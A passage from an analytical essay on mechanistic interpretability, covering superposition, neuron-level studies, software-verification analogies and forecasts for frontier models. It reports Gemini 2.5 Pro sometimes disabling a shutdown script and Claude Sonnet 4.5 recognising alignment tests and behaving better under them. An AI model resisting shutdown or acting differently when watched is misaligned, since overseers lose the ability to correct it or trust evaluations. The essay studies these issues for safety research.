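Neuron 1 responds to all five features and neuron 2 to four of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neither neuron can be interpreted alone. For example, a value of 0.31 on neuron 1 could indicate feature B or feature E.

A later layer can still distinguish the features. To score a feature, it multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's row of the table and adds the results. If only A is active, A scores 1, B and E score 0.31, and C and D score −0.81. Ignoring scores below 0.5 leaves only A.

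But if A and C are active together, their values add up to 0.19 and 0.59. A and C then score 0.19 each, while B scores 0.62. As a result, the later layer wrongly detects B and misses A and C.

Such errors matter little if features are rarely active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. Half of the possible pairs cause an error, so errors occur on about one input in 2,000. If each feature were active on 30% of inputs, two or more would be active together on 47% of inputs. Researchers publishing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that small models with two dimensions do arrange rarely active features as a pentagon.

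If large models work this way, someone studying one feature also has to know which others might be active at the same time. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the packing by giving each feature its own unit.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, two features could lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron would respond to both features, yet the features would not interfere, and a rotation would separate them.

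There is also less evidence that networks compute with superposed features than that they store them. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* notes that concrete examples are scarce. It describes a small network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, but relied only partly on the mechanism the researchers had built by hand for the same task.

A network can also look tangled because researchers have chosen the wrong unit of analysis. The Anthropic researchers found that toy models trained on a limited set of examples looked messy when examined feature by feature, but simple when examined one training example at a time.

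### The argument from compression

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that people could understand a large model even with better tools. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Reducing the model to such an explanation would mean compressing it more than a billionfold. They argue that if this were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

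They also argue that compression loses rare cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the risky ones. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's point that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

Software is a partial counterexample. Nobody can hold a million-line program in mind or reduce it to a paragraph. Engineers at Airbus had to understand Astrée's conclusion and the assumptions behind it, but they did not have to read its huge invariants. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network could be as long as the network if a machine could check it and the conclusion were short.

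A sound abstraction simplifies a system by giving up precision, but it still covers rare cases. For example, the shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues guaranteed a lower accuracy but still covered every input.

Researchers' labels for features and neurons have no such guarantee. They usually describe typical examples, and an unusual input may activate the same neuron for another reason. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on a different dataset other kinds of sentence activated it most. Their objection is therefore strong against most current explanations, but it doesn't rule out longer explanations that a machine can check.

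Chris Potts of Stanford University, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to a related claim that faithful explanations inevitably become too complex to use as systems grow. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This helps only up to a point, since many programs are also closed and deterministic, and Rice's theorem still applies to them. Complete access to a network lets researchers run any experiment they want, but it doesn't reduce the number of experiments they need.

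Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. But a program with a backup for every procedure would also keep working if one were removed, so this doesn't show that the layers lack distinct functions.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable components, and toward more immediate safety work. Lindsey gives mainly practical reasons, so the change is not evidence that the aim is impossible.

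### The case for studying neurons directly

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented some of that evidence.

One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

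The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the small networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

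Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each side, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable.

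The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations count, so Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. He describes a neuron that, during training, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call these unrelated, but the way it developed connects them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more technical study at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They grouped each neuron's activations by how earlier neurons cause them and how later ones use them. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were truly polysemantic, and one whose main role involved Colorado had a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description based on typical examples could easily miss such a role.

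Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an open Llama model activates for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel author. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description from Transluce, a research nonprofit, covered only when the neuron activates and did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

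They also examined how the model recalls facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. The facts were therefore spread out but still interpretable. An explanation of even a simple fact may have to cover many neurons and how they combine.

### Uses in safety work and remaining objections

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour through its neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

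The researchers also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlike the percentages of readable neurons, these are level 2 results, and they don't depend on every neuron having a single function.

Cammarata's essay drew strong criticism. Newsroom America reports that Potts, despite his defence of interpretability, called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is very different from knowing how they produce an answer. Goodfire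 also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes Goodfire's talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

Some features may exist only in combinations of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that Cammarata revisited, and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had identified among single neurons. The early layers were already the easiest part of the network to read, so architectural problems in the late layers cannot explain this result. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

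A method can also produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Claims about neurons therefore need comparisons with random networks or random groupings of neurons.

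There is also no agreed way to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) considers this a central gap in theory and suggests looking for components that training strengthens or weakens together. In software, the procedures in the source code are an obvious place to start dividing a program.

### Evidence that the parts are separable

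Neurons could be readable and still be impossible to study separately, just as a program could consist of clear one-line procedures that all depend on each other. There is good evidence that each neuron affects the rest of the network in a simple way, which helps. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so its entire contribution at any token depends on a single number. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. However, any number of later components may use that output.

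The work would also be easier if only a few neurons mattered at a time. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Starting from Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.93, a 2.9% rise would be 0.056, more than half the increase that corresponds to a tenfold cut in training compute.

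inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the number of important neurons changes with size. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table compares the smallest and largest dense model in each family.

| Family | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
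|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but the number grew more slowly than model size. Explaining one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 20 times as much work as in the smallest if neurons can be studied independently, and about 420 times as much if every pair of neurons has to be checked. The largest model would have 41 billion pairs.

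The study also suggests that part of the apparent order in mixture-of-experts models comes from the router. In two such models, neurons looked selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. When the researchers sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire studied.

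Part-by-part analysis would be especially valuable if its results could be reused when a model changes. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned earlier. An auditor could concentrate on the neurons that changed most, as Infer checks only the procedures affected by a code change. This applies only to versions of one model, because the neurons in a newly trained model don't match up with those in the original.

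The most important test is whether separate descriptions add up to an explanation of the whole network. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe individual neurons. Another model was 95% accurate at using a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy, because a rough idea of the topic may be enough. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair.

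That result concerns one neuron at a time. If a model's predictions depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, small errors in each description could add up to large ones. Anthropic's attribution graphs replace all the neuron blocks at once, but researchers have to add the errors back to recover the original output. Transluce's work from November 2025, which inneratom-ai cites, showed that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful. This is evidence that descriptions can combine for selected behaviours, but it doesn't show that they can for everything a model does.

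A stronger experiment would replace thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once, on text that the describing agents had never seen, including rare and deliberately misleading inputs. If performance fell only slightly, even as more neurons were replaced, analysts could study each part separately without checking every combination. None of the 2026 studies of neurons reports such a result for a whole language model. It is also unclear how far their findings apply to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

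## Estimating when interpretability will reach frontier models

People who forecast their own projects tend to add up the steps they can foresee and leave out the setbacks they can't. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s, instead looks at how long similar finished projects took. The forecaster uses the middle of that range as a first estimate, then adjusts it for whatever is special about the new project. Planners use the method for railways and bridges, where they have many finished cases. Software analysis supplies only a handful, so its history can give a starting point for interpretability but not a precise date.

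### How long software methods took

The lag is the number of years between a method's first publication and its use on an artifact of industrial size. Some dates below are approximate, because methods emerge over several papers and tools come into use gradually.

| Method | First published | Industrial use | Lag | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic | 1969 | seL4, 2009 | 40 years | 5, for functional correctness |
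| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | Astrée, 2003 | 26 years | 5, for run-time errors only |
| Model checking | About 1981 | Static Driver Verifier, about 2006 | 25 years | 5 for single rules, 2 for the bugs it found |
| Separation logic | About 2001 | Infer, about 2014 | 13 years | 2 |

The median time from a method's publication to its use in industry is 25.5 years. Adding two more methods from the same history does not change it. Decision diagrams took 13 years to go from Bryant's 1986 paper to production use at Intel, and symbolic execution took about 31 years to go from King's 1976 description to Microsoft's SAGE.

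The strongest result in the table took the longest, and the weakest took the least time. The 40-year wait for seL4's proof understates the wait for equally strong results on the largest programs, because seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code. Nobody has yet proved full functional correctness for a program of a million lines, 57 years after Hoare's paper, so the history of software gives only a minimum for how long a complete account of the largest systems takes.

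### Methods that stalled

Every method in the table succeeded, so the median shows only how long a method takes if it succeeds. Failed methods are harder to collect because those that nobody revived leave few papers and no users. UCLA Secure Unix and PSOS, the early kernel projects that barely got past their specifications, are setbacks within Hoare logic's 40 years rather than failed methods, since later teams succeeded with related ideas.

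Interpretability is young enough for its failures to be easy to find. AI Frontiers lists several:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, shows what kind of image activates a neuron most. Examples that researchers had not picked for their clarity were often too strange to match with any human concept.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned.
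- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority.

Other results held up only in part. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a well-known method for editing a model's knowledge. Researchers used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome as well. But the method overrode the old fact without removing it. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome".

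One way to include failures is to give each stalled method an infinite lag and recalculate the median. Adding one stalled method to the four lags in the table gives a median of 26 years, adding two gives 33, and adding three gives 40. With four, half the lags are infinite and there is no finite median. Nobody knows how many stalled methods to add, so any date based on the table assumes that interpretability succeeds.

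Some stalled methods also come back. Researchers largely gave up on reading single neurons because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things, but Goodfire's 2026 work has revived the approach.

### An illustrative calculation

*Zoom In* appeared in 2020. A lag of 25.5 years from then ends in mid-2045, 18.5 years after January 2027. These 18.5 years, *R*, are the time remaining if interpretability advances as fast as software analysis did in the decades when people did nearly all the work.

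AI now does some of that work. If a share *p* of the remaining work goes *k* times faster, and the rest goes no faster than before, the time left is

*R* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

This formula is Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 5, the time left is 18.5 × (0.3 + 0.14), or about 8.1 years, which ends in early 2035. Both values are guesses, used only as an illustration. The table shows the year for other values.

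| Share that speeds up | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 2040 | 2038 | 2037 | 2036 |
| *p* = 0.7 | 2039 | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 2037 | 2032 | 2030 | 2028 |

Beyond a certain speed, increasing the share of work that AI accelerates (*p*) saves more time than making AI faster at that work (*k*). Starting from *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 5, doubling *k* saves 1.3 years, while raising *p* to 0.9 saves three years. At *p* = 0.7, even infinitely fast AI would leave five and a half years of work.

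The first of two reasons to doubt that *p* is very high comes from Anthropic, which uses AI agents as heavily as almost any company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six times as many hours as employees. The company did not become six times as productive, because human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Interpretability researchers with thousands of machine-written explanations have the same problem, and they have no exact checker that could replace reading them.

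The other reason is that labour on the final project accounts for only a small part of the historical lags. Astrée's developers started in late 2001 and had their proof two years later, so 24 of the 26 years had passed before the project began. Those years went into theory, faster computers and finding a customer with a suitable problem. According to Wiblin, interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Two hundred people could supply Astrée's 30 person-years in about two months. If interpretability lacks an idea, more labour won't help unless AI can also produce that idea.

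### How much AI speeds up research

The best measurement of AI's effect on research comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

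Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the earlier pace covers March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. Outsiders can't check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

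METR measured the pace of the whole development process, including the parts that AI doesn't speed up, so its estimate of 2 is closer to an overall speed-up than to *k*. An overall speed-up of 2 halves *R* and gives early 2036. Using the estimate as *k* instead, with *p* = 0.7, gives 2039. The illustrative date of 2035 assumes an overall speed-up of about 2.3, which is within METR's range. The low end of that range gives 2043, and the high end gives 2033.

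A larger problem is that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where a benchmark can score the answer. Some interpretability work fits this description. For example, an agent can label a neuron, predict which new texts will activate it, and be scored on those predictions. Checking whether an explanation has left out something important is a much less well-specified task, and AI may speed it up far less.

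The speed-up may also grow. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the overall speed-up started at 2 and doubled every four years, researchers would finish the 18.5 years of work by mid-2032.

### Other starting points and a moving target

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column uses *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 5.

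| Assumption | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median lag, counted from 2020 | 2045 | 2035 |
| Counted from feature visualisation in 2015 | 2040 | 2032 |
| Counted from sparse autoencoders in 2023 | 2048 | 2036 |
| Infer's lag of 13 years (level 2) | 2033 | 2029 |
| seL4's lag of 40 years (level 5, functional correctness) | 2060 | 2041 |
| Median after adding two stalled methods | 2053 | 2038 |

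The estimate depends much more on the choice of level than on the starting year. The Infer row also lets us test the whole approach. Interpretability has already produced level 2 results on frontier models, well before the row's date of 2029, so the software lags were too pessimistic for findings that people act on.

All these dates assume that the system being analyzed doesn't change. seL4's kernel barely grew while its team added proofs, but AI developers replace their models. If a complete analysis takes two years and a new model appears every six months, the analyzed model will be four generations old by the time the analysis is finished. To keep up, researchers would have to reuse three-quarters of the work from each model on the next, leaving only six months of new work.

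New models may also be harder to explain. Suppose each calendar year's releases add *w* years of work to the 18.5 already outstanding, and a speed-up of 2.3 lets researchers complete 2.3 years of work in that time. They catch up in 2041 if *w* is 1, in the late 2080s if *w* is 2, and never if *w* is 2.3 or more.

METR's finding bears on both interpretability and model development, because it measured how fast frontier models are advancing. If AI doubled the speed of both, interpretability would arrive sooner, but models would be just as advanced by then as they would have been without the speedup. This would not help anyone who wants to understand models before they reach some dangerous capability. And if AI helps most with well-specified tasks, it may well speed up model development more than interpretability.

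### Published forecasts

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic also has a nearer target, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

Comparing the longer-term goal to an MRI scan makes it more modest than it may sound. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in AI Frontiers that a scan can show which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. A tool that found most problems without explaining the model's underlying computation would be an excellent level 2 tool.

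The 2027 target is hard to judge, even with a year left, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. If an auditor finds 18 of 20 problems planted in a model, its detection rate is 90% for planted problems but still unknown for the rest.

Nanda had already lowered his ambitions for interpretability by July 2025. Wiblin summarises the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably no longer achievable, because competition would push companies to deploy human-level AI before researchers could understand it deeply. He hoped for tools that could find deceptive models with medium reliability and be used alongside other safeguards.

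Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be very useful. If the two rates are independent, such a tool would detect a given concept at a given moment 81% of the time. That could expose a model that schemes often, but finding no scheming would be weak evidence that a model never schemes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott advised planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not work out. Cammarata thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared, but gives no date. He reports readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. They disagree mostly about what readable neurons will lead to, and no experiment has yet settled that question for a whole language model.

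Forecasts about software verification give a rough test of whether forecasters are too cautious. In December 2025 Kleppmann thought that fully automated proof writing was plausible within a few years. Ten months later, Anthropic published Claude's proofs about 123 libraries. A lag table made in 2025 would not have predicted this. But proof writing already had an exact checker and needed cheap labour, so its unexpected progress is weak evidence about the parts of interpretability that have no such checker.

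### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped treating complete explanations as their main goal. In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly helps prepare for advanced AI. They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They said most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involved large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

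Their main example came from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this without fully explaining the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did no better than this simpler method.

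The team also reconsidered its own work on autoencoders. In 2024 it had found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but as Smith and colleagues explain, nobody knew what a lower error implied about what autoencoders were good for. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false.

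They now recommend checking progress with "proxy tasks", such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. A proxy task has a definite answer, so it turns part of a vague problem into the kind of work that AI speeds up most. This would raise *p* in the calculation above. But researchers may optimise for the proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a poor test and still miss real deception.

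The team prefers the simplest method that works, even if it doesn't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. This was useful safety research, but it didn't bring mechanistic interpretability closer to explaining a frontier model.

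One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have planned the discoveries of Newton or Darwin by asking which problems would be useful within ten years. Smith and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and want part of the field to continue it. They answer "Maybe?" to the charge that they are giving up, and agree that they have given up on complete reverse-engineering, though not on making AI safe.

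Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had changed its aim. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail. Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's thinking, both in Anthropic's models and in others. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

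### Comparison with the move to bug finding

Some software developers made similar decisions. RacerD's team gave up a planned proof because Facebook's engineers needed help immediately, and Anthropic's researchers likewise have incidents to investigate now. Google relied mostly on simple checks while many useful ones remained to be written, much as Smith and colleagues try prompting before more elaborate methods. Researchers in both fields also began judging tools by what people could do with them instead of by their internal accuracy.

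The comparison fails in two respects. First, Coverity's developers knew exactly what they were giving up, because soundness had a definition and a customer who needed a guarantee could buy a sound analyser. Interpretability researchers have set aside a goal that has no agreed definition and that nobody had reached on a large model. Second, a missed problem may be more serious in a model, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently during an audit, unlike a program with an ordinary bug.

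In software, bug finding did not replace proof. By the end of 2009, the year of the first seL4 proof, Coverity had about 700 customers. Different people with different funding did the two kinds of work. Some interpretability groups still aim for complete explanations, including Goodfire and the OpenAI researchers who train sparse models. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research during the company's talks with Goodfire. If those groups keep their funding, the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic may not delay complete explanations by much. If most of the field follows those two companies, the lag table becomes a poor guide, because it describes methods that people kept working on.

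### A judgement for each level

Interpretability reached **Level 1**, where the method runs, on frontier models in 2024. Developers can expect to repeat this for each new model, usually before release, but outsiders mostly can't because the weights are secret. A change of architecture could interrupt this, and testingthewaters thinks the recent neuron methods may stop transferring to new models if fully recurrent models, which pass an internal state from one step to the next, become the norm.

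The work on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 reached **Level 2, findings people act on**, five years after *Zoom In*. That is much sooner than Infer's 13 years would suggest, probably because the researchers worked for the company that made the model and lost only some time when a lead was false. Useful findings will very likely become more common. It is much less likely that anyone will be able to show by the end of 2027 that interpretability reliably detects most problems, because that requires counting the problems it missed.

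**Level 3 is a tested explanation of a chosen behaviour.** Researchers can already produce one for some single answers. The next step is to explain why an agent did something over a session of many thousands of tokens, and there is a better than even chance that researchers will do this regularly by about 2031. Much of the work should speed up because agents can propose explanations and run the interventions themselves, and each intervention has a measurable result. The main obstacle is that existing methods have no good way to connect explanations of separate tokens.

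**Level 4: most of the computation.** Researchers have perhaps a one in five chance of reaching this level on a current frontier model before 2035. They may explain an old frontier model long before they can explain the newest one. The closest precedent may be the retrained version of InceptionV1, a small image classifier that Cammarata calls the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. His impression is weaker evidence than a test would be. Smith and colleagues suspect that models combine some readable structure with a long tail of messier rules that also matter for performance, and that nearly all the successes so far concern the readable part. If so, progress could slow when researchers turn to the messier rules. A successful experiment that replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions would justify a much earlier date.

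**Level 5: a guarantee.** For narrow properties, the networks that verifiers can handle grew from about 13,000 parameters in 2017 to 138 million in 2026, or 2.8 times a year. If that rate continued, they would reach a trillion parameters, the scale of the largest open models, in 2035. The largest transformers in the 2026 verification competition had only 76,000 parameters, and growth at the same rate from there would reach a trillion in 2042. The guarantees would probably cover only small changes to particular inputs, and they might come without any explanation of how the model works.

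We can't use the history of software verification to estimate when anyone will be able to guarantee that a frontier model will never deceive its users. Every proof in that history started from a specification, and nobody has written one for deception. Wiblin also quotes Nanda as saying that people should not expect this kind of certainty from any field of safety research.
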